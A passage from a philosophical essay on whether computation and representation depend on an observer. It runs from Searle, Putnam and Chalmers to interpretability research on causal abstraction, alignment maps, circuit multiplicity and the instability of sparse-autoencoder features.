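Dennett's strategy stops at parts so simple that a machine can replace them, like the switch that writes a 0 when a column has two 1s in it. Searle thinks this leaves out a reader, because the switch contains only voltages, and somebody still has to decide that one voltage is a 0 and another is a 1.

### Searle's argument from symbols

Searle had already attacked the computer model of the mind with his Chinese Room, in which he imagined himself running a program for understanding Chinese without understanding a word of it. He took this to show that handling symbols correctly isn't enough to give them meaning. But the Chinese Room took it for granted that computers contain symbols, and he later decided that this was a mistake. His new argument goes roughly like this:

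1. Computation, by the textbook definition, is the manipulation of symbols such as 0s and 1s.
2. Physics does not define symbols. A 1 can be a voltage, the position of a cog or the presence of water in a pipe, and no physical property makes these the same symbol.
3. So something is a symbol only because somebody treats it as one.
4. So nobody could discover that a brain, or anything else, is a computer in its own right. People can only assign a computation to it.
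5. Splitting a computation into simpler steps doesn't help, because the simplest steps, such as writing a 0, are still operations on symbols.

If this is right, Dennett's last and stupidest homunculi need one more homunculus, outside the series, to read their marks as symbols.

Searle gives the example of the wall behind him, which he says is running WordStar, a word processor of the time. So many molecules are moving in the wall that some pattern in their movements has the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs.

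Searle's claim that computation needs an observer doesn't depend on his claim that computation is everywhere, even in a wall. He expects that a stricter definition of computation could exclude the wall, for instance by requiring the right causal relations among the states. He would still say that the symbols in a real computer exist only relative to the people who use them. An object in nature might have the shape of a chair, he says, but it can't be functioning as a chair unless somebody uses or regards it as one.

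### Rocks, clocks and dials

In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published a more careful version of the complaint that computation is everywhere. An automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A simple one might alternate between states A and B. A rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07 is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, so we can use "A" for every condition it is in during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and "B" for every condition it is in during the others. The rock has then gone through ABABABA, just as the automaton would.

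Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objects that an automaton's rules cover what would happen in other circumstances as well as what did happen. If state A leads to state B, the rock must go from A to B even if a passing lorry shakes it, and Putnam's labelling doesn't guarantee that. An automaton can also have rules for states it never enters in a given run, and the labelling doesn't connect those states to the rock.

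Chalmers then shows that his own objection is easy to get around. A rock with a clock (a part that steps through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it) and a dial (a part that stays where it is set) implements every automaton that takes no inputs, and satisfies the counterfactuals too. He concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, and turns to ones with inputs and outputs.

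These are harder to fake, but still too easy. One device might print 0 whatever number it receives, while another works out whether each number is prime and then prints 0 either way. If the first device has a dial and also keeps a record of its inputs, each sequence of inputs leaves it in a different state. We can pair each of those states with the state the prime tester would be in after the same inputs, so by the definition so far, the first device is testing for primes too.

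Chalmers's solution is to treat the automaton's state as a list of values. Each value must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another according to the automaton's rules. Very few things have the structure needed to implement a complicated automaton of this kind, and a wall does not.

Other philosophers have proposed different restrictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes one from Anderson and Piccinini (2024), who require that a physical state tell us no more about the rest of the computation than its symbol does. The entry's example is a rock that warms one degree at a time while we read its temperatures as 0, 1, 0, 1. The rock fails because its temperature reveals which of the 0s we have reached, and the symbol 0 does not. Endicott (1996), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*,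 distinguishes the capacity to run a program from actually running it. A wall may have states that match WordStar, but to run WordStar it would need a stored copy of the program that interacts causally with the rest of the device.

Not everyone accepts that unrealised possibilities matter. Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* is a rejoinder to Chalmers, and Chalmers mentions Tim Maudlin's worry about how a connection could affect conscious experience while it is idle. This may be a serious problem for computational theories of consciousness, but it isn't much of a problem for saying which program a machine runs, because a program covers many possible inputs and most of its instructions are idle at any given moment.

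### Who decides which voltage is a 1?

That disposes of the wall, but Searle said in advance that such restrictions would not touch his main point about observers.

Searle's main point depends on the word "intrinsic", which Endicott complains he uses in three senses. An intrinsic property can be one that lower-level facts determine, one that we can define in physical terms, or one that exists independently of any observer. Searle's second premise is that we can't define symbols in physical terms. His third is that they exist only for an observer, which doesn't follow from the second. Preston's *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence* gives the example of the heart, which pumps blood whether or not anyone treats it as a pump, even if physicists have no use for the concept of a pump.

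The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini offers an account of what makes something a digit without appealing to an observer. He argues that computing systems are mechanisms and that a mechanism can compute without representing anything. According to BSPS's *Physical Computation*, a review of his book, he holds that a computing mechanism has the function of processing vehicles according to rules, and that digits are vehicles that the mechanism itself can unambiguously distinguish. So a circuit contains two kinds of digit if high and low voltages reliably have different effects in it. Piccinini presented the account on a philosophy blog in *Does Computation Require Representation?*, where a reader asked whether simple enzymes would count as computers too. Perhaps they would, but that would be a much smaller problem for the account than implying that a wall runs every program.

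Preston thinks that Searle is still right about something. Somebody had to decide which voltage would be 0 and which would be 1, and they could equally well have decided the other way. A simple circuit shows how much depends on this. Suppose its output voltage is high only when both of its inputs are high:

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
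| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

A circuit that outputs high voltage only when both inputs are high can be read as computing either "and" or "or", and nothing in the circuit favours either reading. It computes "and" if high voltage means 1, because it then outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high voltage means 0, it computes "or", because it outputs 1 whenever at least one input is 1.

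Preston prefers to say that computation depends on a past act of assignment, not on an observer, so he doesn't conclude that it is a matter of opinion. He compares it to currency. A piece of paper is a banknote because somebody with the authority once gave it that status, and it remains one whatever a passer-by thinks.

This seems right about the names "and" and "or", but Dennett doesn't need them. To end the regress of ability, he needs parts that do their jobs without intelligence, and the circuit gives a high output for two high inputs whatever anyone calls it. Searle agrees that the voltages change by themselves. The circuit needs somebody only to make its output mean "true" or "1", and that is part of the regress of meaning, which Dennett's strategy didn't end anyway.

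### Assigned arithmetic and unassigned features

Searle doesn't think the homunculus is a problem for ordinary computers. For the kind "you buy in the store", he says, "each user is the homunculus in question". Artificial neural networks run on computers of that kind. Engineers decided which voltages count as 0s and 1s, which strings of bits stand for 1.5 or −0.1, and which number stands for which token. So even if Searle is right about brains, we can still say that a network multiplies and adds.

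Nobody made any such decision about the directions in the middle of the network, so by Preston's standard, which requires a historical act, the coffee feature has no assigned meaning. A label that somebody adds afterwards is at best a new assignment. Preston mentions stones that people find on a beach and use as paperweights. A researcher could adopt a feature in much the same way, by turning it up whenever she wants the model to talk about coffee. That wouldn't show that the feature had anything to do with coffee before she started using it.

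But the feature's meaning is less open than that of the voltages in the circuit. The feature sits between inputs and outputs that already have meanings, because people chose the tokens. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, suggest that internal states might get their contents from their position between inputs and outputs. Their example is a task with two pairs of pictures, say two shapes and two faces. The correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm checks the shapes, checks the faces, and then checks whether the two results agree. If a network carries out this algorithm, the internal state that plays the role of the second check is about whether the faces match, even though nobody assigned it that content.

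This is an attractive answer to Searle, though it assumes that there is a fact about which algorithm the network carries out.

### Any algorithm in any network

Researchers test such claims with an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into a new set of numbers in which particular numbers correspond to the algorithm's variables. Suppose the input shows matching shapes and different faces, so the network's answer is "no". The researcher runs the network on a second input, in which the faces match, copies the number for "do the faces match?" from that run into the first run, and lets the first run finish. If the network carries out the algorithm, its answer should change to "yes". The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. If the answers match for every swap, researchers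 call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network.

This test applies Chalmers's lesson by checking what would happen under conditions that didn't arise by themselves. But it can't easily meet his requirement that every part of the algorithm have its own physical region, because features share neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work on the matching task found no set of neurons that played the role of each check. The researchers first had to rotate the activation space so that a variable could correspond to a direction.

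Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function whatsoever. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network, provided that:

- one can list the possible inputs one by one, as one can with texts;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
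- in every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer;
- the network gives the right answers.

These conditions are fairly easy to meet. Sutter and colleagues also prove that transformers with random starting weights almost certainly satisfy the condition about different activations, if we ignore rounding.

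The theorem depends on how much the map can do. Every input produces different activations, so the activations identify the input. The map can then compute the value that the algorithm's variable should have for that input, write it into one slot, and keep the rest of the information in other slots. When a researcher changes the value in that slot, the result is usually a combination that no real input produces. The map can turn this combination back into activations that make the network give whatever answer the algorithm requires. The third condition guarantees that such activations exist.

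Chalmers's lazy device worked in the same way. It recorded its inputs and gave the right outputs, which was enough to pair it with any automaton that gave the same outputs. Here the activations serve as the record. Chalmers avoided this result by requiring separate physical regions, but an unrestricted alignment map ignores them. Geiger and colleagues therefore describe the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's and Searle's.

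A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained some maps. They began with a small three-layer network that had learned a numerical version of the matching task. Accuracy fell substantially in the third layer with linear maps, but not with non-linear ones. Someone who tried only linear maps might take the drop as a discovery about where the network stores the results of its checks. Non-linear maps even reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

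They also used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million weights. The task was to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody. The right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. Only the models with 160 and 410 million weights learned the task, but the non-linear maps could also align the algorithm with the two smaller models. With random weights, the alignment was perfect at every size. The theorem does not cover the smaller models or those with random weights, because it applies only to networks that solve the task.

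A model with random weights has no method for finding the recipient of a mango. The researchers had trained the alignment map, itself a neural network of up to eight layers, on the algorithm's own answers, so that ability must have been in the map. The trade-off between representations and their users applies here too. A capable enough interpreter needs almost nothing from the representation, and an unrestricted alignment map is such an interpreter.

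Some of the results are less alarming, because they suggest that a trivial alignment may exist but be useless for new cases or very hard to find. The maps failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in the training sentences. In the matching task, accuracy stayed at around 50% for an algorithm that stores the first object and does everything else at the end, though Sutter and colleagues suspect that a larger map would have done better.

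### Linear maps: a fact or a choice?

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate or stretch the activation space but not bend it. Do we discover this restriction in the network or impose it?

The best argument that we discover which variables a network represents, rather than decide it, is that each layer starts by computing weighted sums of the activations it receives. The next layer can therefore use a variable that lies along a direction in a single step, while one like the colour of the board-game piece takes more computation. But networks have many layers, and later ones can do that computation. So the architecture determines which variables are easy for the network to use, but we still have to decide how easy a variable must be to use before we count it as represented.

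Sutter and colleagues found another reason to favour linear maps. They followed the Pythia model with 410 million weights through its training, and it began to learn the task with the names at about step 3,000. The most complex map was nearly perfect throughout, even before training, so its accuracy was no guide to what the model had learned. The linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance. They find this intuitively persuasive but say they can't turn it into a formal justification. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned some of the task itself.

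Linear maps are too restrictive for some networks. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's magnitude. A researcher who looked only for directions would miss the symbol's position.

Linear maps can also be too permissive. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a competent language model. The neuron is −1 if the subject of a sentence is a man and +1 if it is a woman, and it has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. To illustrate with invented numbers, let $g$ be this neuron's value and let $n$ be the model's value for grammatical number, which makes the next verb plural when it is positive. "The man" gives $(g, n) = (-1, -0.5)$ and "the woman" gives $(1, -0.5)$, so both correctly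 get a singular verb.

Now re-describe these values with the linear map

$$u = g + n, \qquad v = g - n.$$

"The man" becomes $(u, v) = (-1.5, -0.5)$ and "the woman" becomes $(0.5, 1.5)$. Copy the woman's $u$ into the man's sentence, leaving $v$ alone, and translate back:

$$g = \frac{0.5 - 0.5}{2} = 0, \qquad n = \frac{0.5 + 0.5}{2} = 0.5.$$

Since $n$ is now positive, the model continues "The man" with a plural verb. The map has connected a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output. This makes $u$ look like a feature by which the model gives women plural verbs, which the model does not do. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature, and they prove that invertible linear maps can produce one whenever two such directions exist and the inputs form sufficiently tight and separate groups. Pure rotations can also produce one, under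 stricter conditions.

Sutter and colleagues found a more worrying case in Llama 3.1, which adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. A natural hypothesis is that it has a variable for carrying a 1, like the column clerk. If so, copying "no carry" from the sum of 18 and 11 into the sum of 27 and 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but when they also allowed the map to stretch and skew two of the dimensions, they found something that behaved just like it.

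But when Sutter and colleagues removed those two dimensions from the layer, the model's accuracy only fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. In the clerks example, by contrast, a stuck carry switch made the sum of six and six come out wrong. The model apparently did its sums without the supposed carry, though this isn't conclusive, because other parts of a network can sometimes compensate for a missing one. Sutter and colleagues also plotted where the ordinary inputs lay. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For a genuine feature, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs.

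So we choose to use linear maps as a rule of thumb, but we can't decide whether a map works on new names or whether the carry dimensions matter to Llama's sums. Searle is right that we learn almost nothing from the claim "this system runs that algorithm" if we allow every possible reading, but it doesn't follow that all readings are equally good.

Geiger and colleagues are more permissive. They accept that a network can implement an algorithm even if only a contorted map connects the two, but they think not every such claim explains much. We usually want to predict what a system will do with new inputs, and a map must use states "native to how the system works" to help with that. They think the right restriction on maps may vary with the kind of system and depends on what we want to explain.

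This leaves the interpreter with some influence over content. If we always chose the algorithm that fits best, the coffee feature's response to "coffin" could never count as an error. Geiger and colleagues suggest that we might prefer an algorithm that fits less well because it is simpler, or because the larger system treats the exceptions as errors. The first reason may depend on what is simple for us, while the second relies on a standard set by the system's own corrections.

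### One step too early

Dennett later changed his mind about the lowest level, for reasons unrelated to symbols. In *Competition in the brain* (2008), he still thought that the strategy of *Brainstorms* was "basically right" and that a machine could replace a neuron, but he had come to believe that he had stopped the regress "at least one step too early".

Dennett regretted having compared the homunculi to a committee. In a computer, every circuit gets all the electricity it needs, however useful it is, and a scheduler shares out processing time in an orderly way. He came to think that neurons have to compete for energy and raw materials, and that the ones that form effective connections win. They are descended from single-celled organisms that had to look after themselves, and they still do. He didn't think this made neurons conscious, because if they were, he said, athlete's foot would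 be too.

Dennett uses the contrast to explain why people feel that a computer could never care about anything. In his view, the reason is that nothing inside a computer is at risk, so it "doesn't have to care", and not that it is made of silicon. This is certainly true of the parts of an artificial network, where a neuron gets electricity even if no later layer uses its output.

He was writing about caring and control, not meaning, but one could try to extend his idea to Searle's question of how anything at the lowest level could count as a sign without an outside reader. A living cell seems like a good candidate. If it responds to a chemical as though food were coming, and no food comes, the cell is worse off whether or not anyone is watching, so the response is a mistake by a standard that no observer assigned.

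Whether neurons get what they need is the wrong standard for most of what we want to explain. When a man mistakes a rope in a shed for a snake, every neuron that raises the alarm may get what it needs, since even a false alarm about a snake is extremely influential in a brain. If needs help to explain why his thought is about snakes, they must be his own needs, because he is the one a snake could bite. So competition among neurons may well help explain caring, but it doesn't give the alarm its meaning, and artificial neurons would not acquire meaningful features just by having to compete for electricity.

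## Whether a trained network has the intermediate parts the strategy needs

Dennett's programmer reaches the lowest level last. By then every switch has a function, because it belongs to a box in her flow chart whose function she has already defined.

A neural network has the switches even before training, when its weights are random and it can't do anything useful. Getting down to parts without intelligence is therefore trivial, and it doesn't show what the activations in the middle represent, because a network that has learned English consists of the same kind of arithmetic as one that has learned nothing. The researcher lacks the flow chart, and she has to find one by grouping the arithmetic into larger parts whose jobs she can describe.

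A designer's flow chart can also be used to settle disputes about how a machine works. A machine might multiply six by eight by repeated addition or by writing three zeros at the end of 110, which is six in binary, and its engineer can say which. If two charts fit a trained network equally well, no engineer can say which one is right.

### One small network, two flow charts

An invented example shows how two charts can fit. A network has two inputs, $x$ and $y$, each of which is 0 or 1, and it should answer "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. Logicians call this function XOR, short for "exclusive or". The network has two neurons in the middle:

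$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 2y + 1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2y - 2x + 1).$$

It answers "yes" if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 2.5.

| $x$ | $y$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 + h_2$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | no |

To draw a flow chart, a researcher has to decide which activations count as "on". If only a 3 counts, the first neuron detects "$x$ but not $y$", the second detects "$y$ but not $x$", and the last step answers "yes" if either is on. If anything above zero counts, the first neuron is off only for "$y$ but not $x$", the second is off only for "$x$ but not $y$", and the last step answers "yes" unless both are on. Both charts give the right answer for all four inputs, but the second swaps the contents of the two neurons.

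An intervention distinguishes the two charts. If both inputs are 0 and the researcher sets the first neuron to 0, the sum falls to 1 and the network still answers "no", as the first chart predicts, since neither neuron is at 3. On the second chart, the first neuron is now off, so the answer should be "yes".

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained slightly larger networks on XOR and counted the charts that fit. Their first example had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to test every sub-network with the rest of the network deleted. 85 sub-networks computed XOR perfectly. Each had, on average, about 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates, giving more than 45,000 possible explanations in total.

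They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for parts of the network that could implement each one. They tested every placement by swapping values between runs, as in the interchange interventions described earlier. Both algorithms had placements that passed every swap, 159 in total. The test assumes that each gate has its own set of neurons, much as Chalmers required separate physical regions, so requiring separate regions doesn't guarantee a single answer either.

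The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one reading of one sub-network. Networks that had to learn several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, probably because they had less spare capacity.

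The conflict is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. A sub-network that can compute XOR with the rest of the network removed may do something different when the whole network runs. A network with spare capacity can also have several routes to the same answer, and a fuller description could include them all. The 536 readings per sub-network do conflict, because they are readings of the same neurons, but Méloux and colleagues checked them only against activations that ordinary inputs produce. In the two-neuron example, one intervention was enough to reject such a reading. So the experiment shows that the field's usual tests don't single out one explanation, though a stricter test might.

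Something similar happens in a real language model. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango. Finding the responsible circuit involves choosing how to disable a connection, how to score a candidate circuit and how large it may be, among other things. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of options, all taken from published software, and 7,561 produced a usable circuit. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each of these circuits into a short statement about which layers it mostly used and how many components it involved.

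Two combinations picked at random led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) was that many components, mostly in early layers, produced the behaviour. The second most common (28%) was that a few components, mostly in late layers, produced it. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their connections.

Much of this disagreement came from comparing large circuits with small ones. Among circuits of the same size, pairs disagreed about the layers 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. The methods therefore detect something about the model, but an analyst who ran only one of them would be far too confident about which layers perform the task. Mahale tested one model on one task, so the percentages may differ elsewhere.

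### Dictionaries of different sizes

A sparse autoencoder produces a list of parts, but not a flow chart. Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would be the list of the network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that such features would have to be unique, complete (nothing missing) and atomic (no smaller features inside them).

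Feature splitting was the first sign of trouble. Trenton Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that a small SAE had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. In a larger SAE, three features replaced it: one for the letters, one for the digits, and one for stretches that encode ordinary text. The split could still be harmless if the larger SAE is only describing the same thing in more detail, as a street map does for a town.

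Leask and colleagues tested whether larger SAEs only add detail. They trained eight on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 features, and inserted features from a larger one into a smaller one. If the reconstruction got worse, the feature's information was already in the smaller SAE and was now counted twice. If the reconstruction got better, the feature contained information that the smaller SAE lacked. Both happened, and the improvements showed that the small dictionaries were incomplete. For example, the SAE with 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure" that had no counterpart in the SAE with 768.

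But larger dictionaries also tend to contain features that aren't atomic, and the training loss explains why. Take a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE could learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, or nine, one for each combination. Suppose "blue" and "square" are directions at right angles, each of length one, and that a blue square activates both at strength 1. With six features, the SAE represents it as $1 \times \text{blue} + 1 \times \text{square}$, and the penalty term adds up the feature values:

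$$1 + 1 = 2.$$

With nine features, the SAE can use a single "blue square" direction halfway between the blue and square directions. The sum of the two arrows has length $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} = \sqrt{2}$, so one feature with a value of about 1.41 gives the same reconstruction and lowers the penalty from 2 to 1.41. The penalty therefore favours combined features when the SAE has room for them, even if the network itself handles colour and shape separately.

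To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large one. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To test these splits, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the labels of the pieces and asked it to pick the original feature from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

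The meta-SAE accounts for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the pieces may leave out much of the Einstein feature. The meta-SAE also favours sparse descriptions, so its own features aren't guaranteed to be atomic. Leask and colleagues don't claim to have found the true units, and they are unsure whether any exist.

### The same data with a different random start

Researchers choose an SAE's size deliberately, but its training also depends on the seed, a number that sets its random starting weights and has nothing to do with the network under study. If an SAE finds the network's own features, changing the seed shouldn't change which features it finds.

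Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random seed. Each SAE had about 32,000 features. They paired features across the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a pair as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the others.

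The unmatched features get worse labels on average, but some are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. Its nearest counterpart in the other SAE responded to fragments inside longer words, so someone who had trained only that SAE would not have known that the country-name feature existed.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, investigated what happens when a feature fails to reappear. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on a layer of GPT-2 and estimated the probability that each feature in one SAE would have a close match in another run. The average was about 75%. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. This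 looks much better than Paulo and Belrose's result, but the studies used different models, and Gerasimov and colleagues used smaller dictionaries and compared only the decoder directions.

The unstable features mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off some stable features, and separately switched off four times as many unstable ones because those are active less often. Losing the stable features did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. The unstable features also tended to concern spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% of the labels for stable features. So a feature for *cof* is more likely to be an accident of the seed than a feature for coffee, though this is only a tendency.

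However, the unstable features together occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not random. Two SAEs can cover the same region with different directions, just as two surveyors can map the same field with grids at different angles and each give the position of any tree. The region here was large, with an effective dimension about 60% of that of the whole space, so knowing it still leaves many possible directions for the features.

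To check that this could explain the instability, they generated data from 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other twenty all lay in one plane. The SAEs found the eighty almost every time, but a feature that an SAE placed in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. The SAEs missed the true features in the plane even though they existed, so disagreement between runs doesn't prove that a network has no true features. But it does make a single run poor evidence of what those features are.

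### Readable features in networks that have learned nothing

People often conclude that an SAE has found something because the labels for its features make sense. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how strong this evidence is by training SAEs on language models with random weights.

Heap and colleagues used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. Some had their normal trained weights, some had the weights from before training, and some had random weights with the same average size as the trained ones. A language model labelled a sample of 100 features from each SAE. It was then given texts with certain words marked, and used the label to predict whether the marks showed where the feature was active. Its predictions scored similarly for random and trained networks in the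 larger models, but noticeably better for trained networks in the smallest ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a fresh random vector for every occurrence of every word, and the scores fell to about the level of guessing.

The control suggests where the readable features come from. In the random networks, the same word still produced the same starting vector every time. If an activation is a sum of a few feature directions, $h = a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

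$$W h = a_1 (W f_1) + a_2 (W f_2).$$

The directions change, but the amounts $a_1$ and $a_2$ don't. A random layer can therefore preserve whatever sparse structure the text already had, and an SAE can find it in the layer's output. Real layers also contain functions such as ReLU, but in Heap and colleagues' small simulations the structure was still there after those were applied.

One feature from an untrained network was active on the word "papers". The language model that labelled it wrote about academic papers, court documents, research and education. The untrained network had only a pattern that reliably occurred with that word. It had never learned anything about documents, so the content of the label must have come from what the labelling model had learned about the word.

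One difference was that features in the later layers of the trained networks were active on a wider range of words. Some of these features also had good labels, as one would expect of a feature for an idea that people can express in many ways. In the random networks, features at every depth were mostly active on only one or a few words. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score for the labels doesn't show that SAEs have found something real in a trained model, not that SAEs find nothing real there.

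Gerasimov and colleagues found that feature stability can distinguish a trained network from a random one when label scores don't. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, hardly any features reappeared from run to run, although the labels could still score well. A feature that is both readable and stable is therefore better evidence of something the network learned than one that is only readable.

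Researchers can also randomize part of the SAE and leave the network alone. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on ordinary language models but froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or kept the decoder's directions within about 37 degrees of where they had started. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for the quality of their labels, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. When the researchers used the features to edit particular facts in the model, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. So even success at changing the output doesn't show that an SAE has found the network's own parts, because largely arbitrary directions can change it about as well.

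### Will better methods find the true parts?

One response is that SAEs are new and that better ones will converge on the same features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) support this with a theorem in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. Suppose every activation is a sum of at most $k$ features, the SAE reconstructs it perfectly using at most $k$ of its own features, and no two different combinations of $k$ features add up to the same vector. Given enough suitable data, any two SAEs that meet these conditions must learn the same features, apart from their order and scale.

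They favour the TopK SAE, which keeps only the $k$ largest feature values instead of penalising feature values. On synthetic data with 16 true features, three of them active at a time, it recovered directions with an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE. On activations from a real language model, paired features from separate runs of the TopK SAE had an average similarity of 0.80, which doesn't mean that 80% of the features were the same.

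The theorem's conditions are hard to meet. It guarantees agreement with $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ examples, where $m$ is the size of the dictionary and $k$ is the number of features active at a time. For the invented data that is $3 \times 560^2 = 940{,}800$. Song and colleagues succeeded with 50,000, so the formula gives far more examples than they needed. But for the dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues, with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time, it gives a number with more than 300 digits. Those SAEs also left about 11% of the variance unexplained, while the theorem assumes a perfect reconstruction.

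Korznikov and colleagues ran a harder test, with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, the TopK SAE found 99.9% of them, and three other leading designs found almost none. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, even TopK missed most of the features. It found 43% and the others found 7–9%, though all four explained about 71% of the variance.

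More training doesn't seem to be enough either. Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data for their TopK SAEs from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%. Standard SAEs with the older penalty had almost no unstable features in the same setting, and Paulo and Belrose also found them more consistent than TopK. Song and colleagues found the reverse on synthetic data. The standard SAEs' reconstructions were less accurate, however.

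Agreement between runs is also weaker evidence than it seems that a method has found the network's true parts. If the penalty favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square", it will do so with every seed, and all the runs will agree on the same wrong division. Repeating the training can expose errors that vary between runs, but not a bias they share. Invented data can expose that bias because the researchers know which features they put in. Nobody knows the true features of a language model in this way, so it is reasonable to hope that better methods will find them, but there is no way yet to check whether they have.

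### Does the choice of purpose bring the reader back?

The other response is to give up the search for a single right set of parts. Williams and colleagues use the name "One True Decomposition" for the idea that such a set must exist, and point out that other sciences do well without this idea. A biologist can study an ecosystem, an animal, an organ or a cell, and which level matters most depends on what she wants to know. On this pluralist view, feature splitting is no more anomalous than one scientist treating a neuron's firing as a single event while another treats it as a sequence of opening ion channels. Leask and colleagues likewise advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits their task.

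Pluralism seems to bring back the homunculus, because if a network's parts depend on what somebody wants to know, perhaps the network has no parts until someone interprets it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a good answer to this. (The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a careless analysis found signs of social emotions in a dead fish.) It accepts that there is no single correct explanation of a network, but requires the researcher to specify three things: the questions $q$ that the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation that she will consider, and a measure $D$ of how wrong an answer is. An explanation $e$ then has an average error,

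$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[D(\text{the network's answer to } q,\ \text{the answer that } e \text{ gives})\big],$$

and the best explanation is the one with the smallest $L$. The researcher chooses the questions, but the network determines the answers. In the two-neuron example, the charts tie if she asks only about the four ordinary inputs. If she also asks what happens when the first neuron is set to 0, the second chart gets it wrong whatever she might prefer.

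So a description can be true regardless of the purpose we choose it for. A census office can break down a population by age or by region, and both tables are correct even if nobody reads them. Similarly, in feature splitting, one dictionary has a single feature for base64 and another has three narrower ones, and all four may describe real regularities in the same activations.

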